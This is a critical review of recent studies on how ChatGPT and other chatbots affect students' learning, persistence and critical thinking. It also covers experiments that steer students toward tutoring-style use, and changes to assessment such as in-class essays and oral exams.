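These studies do not show that ChatGPT harms critical thinking. The corrected averages are near zero or slightly positive, and most of the experiments tested planned use in courses, whereas the surveyed teachers worried about students who delegate assignments to AI on their own. Microsoft's research review, *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), concludes that using general chatbots without guidance or guardrails can harm critical thinking. Microsoft sells AI tools to schools, so it had little reason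 to exaggerate that risk, though it would also benefit if schools bought guided tools instead.

### A course that used ChatGPT as a thinking partner

Zahra and colleagues' pilot is one of the few studies to measure critical thinking with a scored test, the Watson-Glaser. In spring 2025, 14 undergraduates in an applied statistics course used ChatGPT as a "thinking partner." They first worked on a problem alone, then discussed it with ChatGPT, then reported what had changed in their thinking. They handed in their chat logs with their homework, and part of their grade depended on how well they had used ChatGPT.

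None of the changes on the test was statistically significant. The average percentile fell from 44 to 37 for drawing conclusions, stayed at 36 for evaluating arguments, and rose from 33 to about 37 for recognizing assumptions. The students' ratings of their own statistical abilities rose on all the statistics items, and their ratings of their AI skills rose on most scales, so self-ratings alone would have made the study look like a clear success.

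The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same students would have scored after an ordinary statistics course. With only 14 students, it had a good chance of detecting only a very large change, roughly 0.8 SD, while normal growth over one semester of college is probably less than 0.1 SD. The data are too limited to support Zahra and colleagues' conclusion that one semester of this teaching does not improve scores on standardized tests of critical thinking. They are also too limited to rule out moderate harm.

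The chat logs contain 442 student prompts, of which 37% described the assignment, 22% made a general request for improvements, and only about 12% involved higher-order questions. This mix hardly changed during the semester. Even in a course designed around dialogue, with credit for doing it well, students mostly used ChatGPT to check and improve their work. Students without such guidance probably have even fewer real discussions with it.

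### Test scores since 2022

No repeated standardized test appears to show a change in American college students' critical thinking since 2022. The United States has no national exam for college students like the one it gives to samples of schoolchildren. Colleges that buy a test such as the CLA decide who takes it, so the average score can change from one year to the next because different students took it. Course exams provide a longer record, but they mostly test knowledge of the subject.

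It is also early to measure AI's effect on graduates. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so students who started that fall and graduated in 2026 were the first to have it for nearly all of a four-year degree. If they score lower than the class of 2019, the pandemic could again be part of the reason.

A useful study would test students in their first year, give them the same test as they graduate, and compare their growth with that of students who graduated before 2022. Researchers would need about 400 students from each of two graduating classes to detect a loss of 0.2 SD between them. A large university could test that many this spring, but it would need to have kept comparable scores from before ChatGPT.

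## Short experiments that compare students with and without AI

Several recent randomized experiments have tested AI's effects over minutes or hours, with mixed results. In one, college students with AI learned somewhat more about a new topic than those without it. In two others, people who had used AI did worse after losing access to it than people who had not used it.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

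For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective college in Vermont, in spring 2025. Their advertisements mentioned a study on learning but not AI, so they had no special appeal to students who liked or disliked AI. Each student came to a computer lab and was randomly assigned one of three topics: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic, and students got 30% right on a short multiple-choice test before studying.

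The students then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Two labs ran at the same time, and the researchers randomly chose which one could use AI. In that lab, each computer had a ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In the other lab, students could use Google and Wikipedia but no AI. Proctors watched both rooms. Everyone then took a five-question test without any help. About a week later, 205 of the students came back for a ten-question test and another essay on the same topic, again without help. They hadn't known that more tests were coming, and only 5% had looked anything up in between.

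On the first test, students without AI got 56% right, and students with access to it scored 7.2 percentage points higher, or 0.28 SD. A week later, students without AI got 50% right, and those who had been given access scored 3.9 points higher, or 0.21 SD. The AI group's unaided essays were also 0.24 SD better. Both of these later results are imprecise. The plausible range for the difference on the later test is about zero to eight points, so AI access may have had no lasting effect, but a large lasting loss is unlikely.

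The later essays are the part of the experiment closest to critical thinking, because the prompts asked students to make and defend judgments, such as which barrier to carbon capture matters most. Graders scored five aspects of each essay, and the AI group's largest gain (0.35 SD) was in the use of evidence and examples. One aspect out of five could easily stand out by chance, but there is no sign here that the AI group argued worse.

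The students with AI also rated their own knowledge about as highly as the other group rated theirs, which is evidence against the worry that AI leaves people with a false sense of understanding.

The gain on the first test is probably somewhat too high. The rules barred students from looking anything up during the test, but about one in ten of those with AI access later admitted to doing so, compared with one in a hundred of the others. Leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. That correction may be too harsh, since almost all the students it removes had AI access, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of the gain. Nobody seems to have broken the rules on the test a week later, so the gain on that test doesn't have this problem, though it is smaller and less certain.

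### From access to actual use

Only about 70% of the students who could use AI did so, which means the 7.2 points are an average over users and non-users. To estimate the gain among users, researchers divide by the share who used it:

gain among users = gain from access / share who used AI = 7.2 / 0.70 ≈ 10 points

A group of 100 students with access to AI would score 720 points more in total than a group of 100 without it. If the whole gain came from the 70 who used AI, each of them would have gained about 10 points. Contractor and Reyes calculate this more exactly and get 10.4 points, or 0.41 SD.

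The calculation assumes that permission to use AI had no effect on students who didn't use it. This seems reasonable, but it would be wrong if students in the other lab resented the AI ban and tried less hard. The calculation also assumes that almost nobody in that lab used AI, and only 1% reported doing so.

### A tutoring gain and a delegation loss

Contractor and Reyes explain their results with a model of a student who divides her effort between research, meaning reading and searching, and writing. She learns from both, and the writing also produces the essay. She chooses how hard to work at each so as to get the most from

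payoff = *a* × knowledge + *b* × essay quality − cost of effort

where *a* and *b* stand for how much she cares about knowing the topic and about handing in a good essay.

AI changes a student's choice of how much to read and write in two ways. If she uses it as a tutor, she can ask about whatever confuses her, so she learns more from each minute of reading. That makes reading more worthwhile, and she does more of it. If she has AI write the essay instead, its quality no longer depends on her work, and her only reason to make an effort is the knowledge itself. She reads and writes less, so she learns less. Delegating also reduces the gain from tutoring, because understanding the topic better no longer improves what she hands in.

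The model fits the familiar student who cares only about the grade. Before chatbots, he still had to learn something about Prohibition to write a decent essay on it, but now he doesn't. In the model, students delegate when AI's essay is good enough compared with their own, and the more they value knowledge, the better AI's essay has to be before they delegate. Better chatbots should therefore increase both the tutoring gain and the temptation to delegate, and the model can't predict which will matter more.

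On average, the tutoring gain was larger in this experiment. Students with AI access spent 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on research, as the model implies. This only weakly supports the model, because Contractor and Reyes built it to account for those results. A better test is whether students who delegated lost their advantage a week later. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and sorted the users by type. The table compares each type, in standard deviations, with all the students who had no AI.

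| How students used ChatGPT | Students | First test | First essay, written with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 46 | +0.34 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Delegating | 7 | +0.29 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who delegated handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. A teacher who graded only the first essays would have ranked the three groups in almost the reverse order of how well they later did alone.

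However, students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the comparison between types has the same weakness as a survey. A student who wanted to understand CRISPR would probably have remembered more about it with or without AI. The delegating group also had only seven members, and its later scores are so uncertain that they fit either a large loss or a moderate gain. Its size is uncertain too, because when the researchers had an AI sort the same logs, it put 18 students in that group. The pattern supports the model, but only an experiment that steers people toward one kind of use can show that delegating caused the drop, and this one randomized only access to AI.

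### How much students expected AI to help

After the last test, the students estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have answered correctly in the other group. Those who had studied without AI thought AI would have raised their score by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect of 3.9 points. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated that it had raised their score by 3.0 points, close to the measured effect.

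Some students in the first group may have imagined having ChatGPT during the test itself, which would have helped a great deal. Others may have seen how quickly a chatbot produces a good answer and assumed, as people often do, that they would learn from it just as quickly. Using it for the task seems to have corrected this assumption for most students, although nearly all of them were already familiar with AI. Students who overestimate the benefit have more reason to study with AI, and they may be disappointed by their exam results.

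### Giving up after ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems that became harder, from 5/6 − 1/3 to problems with three steps. Half had a chatbot, GPT-5, next to the problems. The researchers had given it every solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. Then the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to work on alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

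The whole session took about 13 minutes. While they had AI, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than the comparison group, but afterwards they solved fewer and skipped more.

This experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the loss. Liu and colleagues removed everyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure everyone left could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass this check with the chatbot's answers. The rule and a simple attention check together removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to remove by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar and took it away at the same point. A third experiment repeated this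 design with reading questions from SAT practice materials.

The table gives the results on the three unaided problems at the end.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved: AI group and others | Effect | Skipped: AI group and others | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% and 74% | −0.45 SD | 20% and 11% | +0.27 SD |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% and 77% | −0.20 SD | 10% and 7% | +0.10 SD |
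| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% | −0.42 SD | 8% and 1% | +0.42 SD |

The second experiment is the largest and has the fairest comparison, so −0.20 SD is the best estimate for fractions. In that experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the evidence that they solve fewer problems, though the differences were in the same direction in all three experiments.

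In both fraction experiments, skipped problems account for about half of the gap in solved problems and wrong answers for the rest. The comparison group had just practiced on about a dozen problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, while many people in the AI group had mostly copied. This difference in practice is a more likely explanation than people forgetting how to do fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels slower. A simpler possibility is that people were annoyed to lose the chatbot and didn't bother because nothing was at stake. Either explanation could apply to a student who switches from a chatbot to a closed-book exam, but she would have a better reason to keep trying.

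After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. Those who reported not using AI solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, which had also worked without help. AI can't have caused that difference, so it must come mostly from the kind of person who chooses not to use AI when it is available. Differences between people probably also explain some of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers, even though the groups had similar scores at the start.

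Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and can't say whether the loss would have lasted until the next day.

### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers, more than half of whom had been coding for at least seven years. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers gave them 35 minutes to write two short programs with it and asked them to work as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant that could produce the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

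The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, or 0.74 SD. That is about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 SD. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to recognize errors.

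The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saving was small partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and supported the research, calls the results preliminary in its own account of the experiment. The company had little commercial reason to publicize a loss of this size.

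Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and again found large differences depending on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz. Four others who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24% and were also the slowest. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two people who had AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, but the last result suggests that people can let AI do the work and still learn if they go back over it.

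*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a later experiment on reading code, suggests that AI doesn't always reduce mental effort. Programmers with AI took 11.2% longer to react on a side task, a sign that they were working harder, but they didn't report a heavier workload or understand the code any better. Using an assistant also takes effort, which doesn't necessarily go into learning.

### Brain activity during essay writing

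The best-known experiment on AI and thinking measured brain activity. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people write essays in three sessions while wearing electrodes on their scalps. One group used ChatGPT, a second used a search engine, and a third used neither. Connectivity, which is how closely the signals from different electrodes are related, was strongest in the group without tools and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from what they had just written.

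Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without it and people from the group without tools used it for the first time. The former ChatGPT users still had lower connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues think that using ChatGPT builds up what they call "cognitive debt."

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without making clear how the results were corrected for chance findings. A "significant connection" in the original study means only that one group's connection was stronger than another's, so the number of such connections doesn't measure how active anyone's brain was. Even truly weak connectivity could reflect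 a different strategy or lower motivation.

The fourth session is the only part that could show an effect lasting after people stop using the tool, and it has the weakest design. People wrote on topics they had already written about, and no group kept its old tool for comparison. If former ChatGPT users had less brain activity than before, familiarity with the topic might be the reason. The paper also contradicts itself on which of the two groups quoted more accurately in that session.

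The quoting result from the earlier sessions is easier to believe, but it doesn't mean much, because people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. Stanković and colleagues point out that the search engine group quoted about as well as the group without tools, so using a tool alone doesn't seem to harm memory.

Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that other scientists warned against reading too much into such a small experiment. In Brazil, Evangelista (2026), in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* ("Cognitive debt or methodological deficit?"), argued that both the study's theory of knowledge and its technique are flawed. The researchers were more careful than some of the coverage. On their project website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they describe the conclusions as preliminary and note that all participants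 came from a few neighboring universities. The study makes it plausible that people think less about an essay when ChatGPT helps to write it, which few people doubted, but it provides very little evidence about lasting harm.

### Advice that was wrong on purpose

In July 2026, news sites reported that access to AI advice had cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. The figures came from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an Italian cartoon. They chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model would probably make up answers about them. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, participants could ask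 the model directly. In the later experiments, they saw one of three wrong answers the model had given earlier.

The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the columns on the right, a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents.

| Experiment | People | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
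| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4, advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The widely reported drop is the largest of the five, but all five are large. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents that drop alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9%, as if both came from the same people. The accuracy figures are averages from the later experiments, for people with no money at stake. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

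Bad advice was bound to lower accuracy if people followed it, so the fall to 9% doesn't show AI's usual effect. The newer chatbots the researchers tried often got most of the questions right. People with AI answered more questions but gave fewer correct answers, which is more interesting than the fall itself. Some of them must have given up an answer they would have got right, or never looked for it. The researchers didn't record whether people searched elsewhere, but someone who already has a confident answer on the screen has less reason to.

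Trusting a tool that is usually right about facts isn't obviously foolish, and nobody had told the participants that this one would be wrong. But when offered a 10-cent reward, people with AI asked for less advice and got 14% to 17% of the questions right, compared with 7% to 11% without the reward. So at least some of them could have questioned the advice without the reward but hadn't bothered. This is mildly encouraging for teachers, since it is easier to give students a reason to check an answer than to restore an ability they have lost.

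### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is probably whether AI let people skip what the researchers later tested. Solving fraction problems and debugging code are skills, so people who copied the answers missed the practice. Contractor and Reyes mostly tested facts and concepts, which a student can learn from a good explanation, and most of their students asked for explanations. If the Middlebury students had later taken a test of essay-writing skill, the seven who delegated might have done worse.

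Another difference is that the Middlebury students had to stay in the lab for most of an hour whether or not they finished early, so delegating the essay gave them no extra free time. Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students without AI improved on their first test score by about 26 points, and students with access to AI improved by about 33. If learning rose in proportion to time, the group with access would have lost its advantage by stopping seven minutes early. A student using a chatbot in her dorm room, with other things to do, might well stop earlier than that. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their results don't imply that AI will raise learning overall.

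Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, asked people to hurry, which encourages them to delegate work to the AI. Such time pressure is closer to a programmer's job, and perhaps to the night before a deadline. Liu and colleagues made delegation easier still by providing a chatbot that already had the solutions.

The participants also had different reasons to learn. The Middlebury participants were strong students who earned lottery tickets for correct answers. The people solving fractions had signed up for a short paid task and had no use for fractions afterwards. College students in a required course fall somewhere in between. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other randomized experiments in which students had AI while learning and then took an unaided test, and the average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD. They left out experiments on professionals and on people recruited online, which excluded the fraction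 experiments and the Trio experiment. That is sensible for a paper about students, but the average therefore omits some of the clearest losses. Publication bias could also have inflated the average.

"AI will diminish critical thinking" can mean that a student thinks less about the task, learns less about the subject, reasons worse in general, or suffers a lasting loss. The table compares each experiment with these four claims.

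| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Knowledge and an unaided essay, up to a week later | Learning less: evidence against, on average |
| Liu and colleagues | The same kind of problem, minutes later | Learning less, and giving up sooner: evidence for |
| Shen and Tamkin | Understanding of the library, minutes later | Learning less: evidence for |
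| Kosmyna and colleagues | Brain activity and memory of the essay | Thinking less about the task: weak evidence for |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Answers given while wrong advice was available | Thinking less about the task: evidence for |

None of these experiments tested whether people reason worse in general. The SAT reading questions come closest, but people answered them right after practicing on similar ones. A standard critical thinking test at the end of each session wouldn't have helped much, because scores on such tests barely change in a semester, let alone in an hour. The longest any of these researchers waited to see whether an effect of AI on learning would last was a week.

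## Experiments that change how students use AI

AI could harm students' learning however they use it, or only when they have it do the work for them. If the harm comes only from delegating, colleges can keep chatbots and try to change how students use them. In the short experiments, people who asked for explanations or hints generally did better later than those who asked for answers. But they had chosen how to use AI, and the groups may already have differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking for explanations or hints helped. Contractor and Reyes found that the few Middlebury students who had ChatGPT write for them had started out with higher test scores than those who used it as a tutor.

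Researchers can avoid this problem by giving all students the same AI and randomly assigning some to get hints instead of answers, or advice on studying with it. They can't randomly assign students to think, so these experiments measure the effect of steering students toward a kind of use. Colleges can also only steer students, so this effect is more useful to them than the effect of the use itself.

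Contractor and Reyes identified six experiments that changed how students use AI. In four of them, the change raised scores on a later test. All six tested what students had learned about a subject, not critical thinking in general.

### Hints instead of answers in Turkish classrooms

The best known of the six is by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), who published it in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. They worked with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the students came from about fifty classrooms in grades nine to eleven, and the experiment took up four 90-minute math sessions. Students heard an ordinary lecture, then practiced, then took an exam without help.

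The groups differed only in how they practiced. One had a plain chatbot that looked and behaved like ChatGPT. Another had a chatbot that gave hints rather than answers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers. The third had no chatbot and used the textbook. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, which was one of the strongest models at the time and is now several generations old.

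During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than without one, and 127% higher with the hint version. On the exam, the students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without one. The hint group scored about the same as the group without a chatbot.

The 17% loss is relative to the comparison group's average, which was low. Contractor and Reyes convert the loss to 0.19 SD, and their figures imply a difference of about 5 points out of 100, roughly 26 instead of 31. Liu and colleagues found almost the same loss, 0.20 SD, when adults practiced fractions with GPT-5, so the result doesn't seem specific to an old model.

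The hint version prevented the loss, but its users learned no more than students with a textbook, even though their practice grades had more than doubled. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the hint version's two changes. Withholding answers may have kept students working, or the teachers' input may have corrected GPT-4, which was not very reliable at math. A newer plain chatbot would make fewer mistakes, but students could also copy its answers with less risk of being wrong.

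### Three emails before an econometrics exam

Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, tested a much cheaper intervention at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT for a required econometrics course, using ten semesters of notes, problem sets and old exams, and gave every student access. Before the final exam in late 2025, a randomly chosen half of the students got three emails about using the chatbot as a tutor. The emails recommended working step by step and checking the answers, and included prompts for generating practice questions.

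Among the 289 students in the analysis, the emails raised final exam grades by 0.22 SD (plausible range 0.02 to 0.41). The share who passed rose from about 65% to 77%. The business students' exam had both open-response and multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of their gain came from the open-response part, where they had to reason through a problem. About a third of the comparison group also reported seeing the advice, often because friends passed it on, so the effect of actually seeing it was probably larger, and Gallegos estimates it at 0.39 SD.

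Earlier emails, sent before the midterm, had only encouraged students to use the assistant. Use rose by 11 percentage points, but midterm grades rose by 0.05 SD, which could easily be chance. Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because the plausible range for the midterm result, −0.17 to 0.28 SD, includes the 0.22 from the final. Students also had more reason to follow advice before the final, because they had to pass the course to move on to the master's stage. The three emails recommending practice questions may have worked partly by reminding students to practice, which helps with or without AI. Still, the experiment used a real exam that mattered to the students, and emails cost very little to send.

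### Scripted questions and compulsory notes

The largest effect is in *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Undergraduates at Michigan Technological University who knew nothing about construction management read slides on its basic concepts. To review them, one group then reread the slides, another asked a course chatbot whatever they liked, and a third asked the same chatbot five scripted questions about each concept. The questions covered the concept's core meaning, its key points, a real example, a concept people confuse with it, and the main misconception about it.

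On an unaided 27-point test, the script group averaged 18.9, the free-use group 15.7 and the slide group 15.4. The standard deviation was about 4 points, so the script group averaged 0.78 SD higher than the free-use group.

An effect that large from five stock questions is hard to believe. The analysis included only 29 students in the script group and 33 in the free-use group. Hou and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 119 participants for incomplete answers, including 8 of 37 in the script group but only 4 of 37 in the free-use group. If the students who gave up on the script were the least motivated, the results would overstate its effect. Hou and colleagues also describe the review period as equal for all groups but later mention that time spent varied.

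The script group outscored the free-use group by about 0.63 SD on the open-ended questions and 0.57 SD on the multiple-choice ones. Hou and colleagues conclude that the script helped with explanation and reasoning but had little effect on factual recall, because only the open-ended questions showed a statistically significant difference. But the two leads are practically the same size, and in groups this small, chance can easily make one result significant and not the other.

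The script may also not have made anyone think harder, since the chatbot, not the student, picked out the key points and came up with the example. The students may have done better because the script led them to read about distinctions and misconceptions that students who used the chatbot freely never thought to ask about. That would still be a benefit, but it would not be practice in reasoning.

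The fourth, smaller gain comes from a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, who gave secondary school students AI for reading tasks and had some of them take notes as well. Contractor and Reyes report that taking notes raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD compared with using AI alone. Students chose how long to spend, so the note-takers may have learned more partly because they worked longer.

### Two experiments without a gain

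Bassner and colleagues randomly assigned 452 programming students at the Technical University of Munich to a 90-minute Java exercise with a tutoring chatbot called Iris, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with no AI. Contractor and Reyes report that both AI groups did better on the exercise. A supervised test afterwards showed that neither had learned more than the group without AI, and that Iris users had learned no more than ChatGPT users. The analysis covers only 275 students, so it could have missed a modest difference.

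The other experiment also tested written advice, but its result differed from Gallegos's. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 students study a new subject. The subject was Esperanto, according to Contractor and Reyes, and the students were at the University of Nottingham. After a 15-minute lesson, they had about 20 minutes for practice questions. One group could browse the web, a second could use ChatGPT, and a third had ChatGPT and brief guidance on using it to learn. The guidance made students less likely to paste the practice questions into the chatbot, but it didn't raise their exam scores. The guided group scored 0.12 SD below the browsing group and the unguided ChatGPT group scored 0.04 SD above it, but both differences could be due to chance.

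Advice can change behavior without raising scores, sometimes because the change is too small to matter much. Suppose half of students would paste in questions, the advice cuts this to a third of students, and pasting lowers a student's score by 0.3 SD. The average score then rises by one-sixth of 0.3, or 0.05 SD. An experiment with about 190 students per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or larger.

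Pasting may also harm students less than it seems to. Franco and colleagues found that students who pasted more did worse on the exam, but those students might have done badly anyway, in which case persuading them to stop wouldn't help much.

The advice may also have reduced how much students practiced. Students who pasted attempted more practice questions, and students with AI attempted fewer on average than those who browsed. In a 20-minute session, a student who stops to ask why an ending changes has less time for the next question. Gallegos's students could follow the advice in their own time, and it included prompts for generating extra practice questions. This is probably the main reason the results differed, but the subjects and tools were also different.

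Franco and colleagues also report that women with high grades benefited most from guided access, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative. Differences between subgroups often don't reappear in later experiments, but if this one does, advice would be less effective for the students teachers worry about most.

### The six results side by side

The table gives effects on unaided tests in standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes calculated most of them. The first column of numbers compares steered with unsteered use of AI. A dash means the experiment had no suitable group without AI.

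| Experiment | How researchers steered students | Steered AI against plain AI | Plain AI against no AI | Steered AI against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Script of five questions | +0.78 | +0.09 | +0.86 |
| Gallegos | Three emails of advice | +0.22 | – | – |
| Bastani and colleagues | Hints instead of answers | +0.18 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Compulsory notes | +0.13 to +0.14 | – | – |
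| Bassner and colleagues | Tutoring chatbot | −0.06 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Franco and colleagues | Brief written advice | −0.16 | +0.04 | −0.12 |

Plain AI did clear harm only in the Turkish experiment, where steering removed it. In Munich and Nottingham, plain ChatGPT did no measurable harm, so there was none for steering to remove. Only students using Hou and colleagues' script did clearly better than those without AI, and that result is the least reliable of the six. The experiments therefore support the idea that delegating causes the harm, but they give much less reason to expect students to learn more from guided AI than from a textbook.

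### Whether students accept tools that withhold answers

The Turkish students practiced in class with the chatbot they were given, but a college student working outside class who gets a hint from her course's tutor can open ChatGPT in another tab for the answer. Some of Yan's students at Tsinghua preferred ChatGPT for this reason.

In Gallegos's comparison group, 95% of students used a general AI tool for studying, but only 49% had used the free assistant built for their own course. They rated it 2.6 out of 5 for usefulness, well below the 4.4 they gave the problem sets. The advice raised the assistant's rating by 0.6 points and its use by 11 percentage points, but didn't reduce the use of other AI tools.

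A hint-only tutor has less benefit if students use a plain chatbot instead. If the tutor prevents a loss of 0.19 SD but half the class uses the chatbot, the class still loses about 0.1 SD on average. The loss could be larger, because the students who switch are probably the ones most inclined to copy.

Students don't seem to dislike guided tools, however. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, students rated the scripted chatbot about as efficient as the unscripted one and slightly more pleasant. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors built AI tools for their own classes, many of them coaches that asked questions or tutors for exam practice. Sixteen times as many students said the tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse.

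Only 2,019 of the 4,898 students in those classes answered the survey, and students who ignored the tools had little reason to respond. About half of the instructors described uneven use, with some students using a tool constantly and others only once. When students wrote about what they valued most, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. Getting the tools to withhold answers was also hard. One instructor rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

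Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment in Berlin in which 334 university students read economics texts with an AI tutor. Those who could use it from the start scored 0.34 SD above students without AI. Those who had to read alone for ten minutes first scored only 0.13 SD above them, a difference that could be due to chance. This is somewhat at odds with the advice to think first and ask AI afterwards, at least for understanding a textbook. Forming an opinion on a disputed question may be different.

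Another approach is to make the work more inviting, so that students want to keep going and have less reason to switch to another tab. AEI, an American think tank, describes an AI tutor that adapted the order of problems to each student. Its users scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten exam than students who had the problems in a fixed order. They had spent more time, made more attempts and had better exchanges with the chatbot, though they hadn't solved more problems or harder ones.

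### In-class essays, oral exams and graded drafts

Colleges can also change what they grade instead of changing the AI tools. Some teachers have moved essays into the classroom, added oral exams or started grading drafts. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students delegate less when knowledge itself is worth more to them, and an exam without AI makes it worth more. If the student with the Prohibition essay had to write about the topic in class, she would have a reason to ask her chatbot why the Eighteenth Amendment passed.

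Stricter grading of take-home essays is less promising. The model implies that a higher reward for quality discourages delegation only among students who could write a better essay than the AI.

Supervision seems to stop students from delegating their work to AI. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, in which signs that students were outsourcing math problems to AI disappeared under supervision. This is good evidence that students do the work themselves while supervised, but it doesn't show that they think better afterwards.

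In-class writing could even reduce students' practice in weighing sources. In an hour, a student can produce an argument from memory, but she can't read three historians who disagree, change her mind and rewrite the essay. Replacing a week-long paper with an hour in class does give teachers better evidence of what she can do alone. Keeping the paper and adding a short supervised test on it would avoid some of the lost practice, though teachers would have more to grade.

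In an oral exam on a finished paper, a teacher can ask why the student trusted one source over another, and a student who pasted in the argument will struggle to answer. Examining 120 students for fifteen minutes each takes 30 hours, which few adjuncts can spare.

*Giving University Exams in the Age of Chatbots* (Ploum, 2026) describes a less restrictive exam in Ploum's course on open-source strategies at the École Polytechnique de Louvain in Belgium. Students may bring a laptop connected to the internet, take as long as they need and discuss the questions with each other. Ploum explains to each student what a good answer would have contained, so students also learn from the exam. This is one teacher's account, without a comparison class, and the format would be hard to copy in a lecture course with hundreds of students.

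Grading drafts rewards the writing process, but a chatbot can produce a rough draft as easily as a polished one. Zahra and colleagues' statistics course showed that grading how students use ChatGPT has a similar limit.

### Teaching students to use AI and to reason

The experiments by Gallegos and by Franco and colleagues in effect tested a very small amount of AI literacy teaching. Only one raised exam scores, so a college can't assume that a general session on using AI responsibly will improve learning. The advice that worked was tied to one course, came shortly before an important exam and included prompts that students could use immediately. A semester-long course might do more than three emails, but neither experiment tested one.

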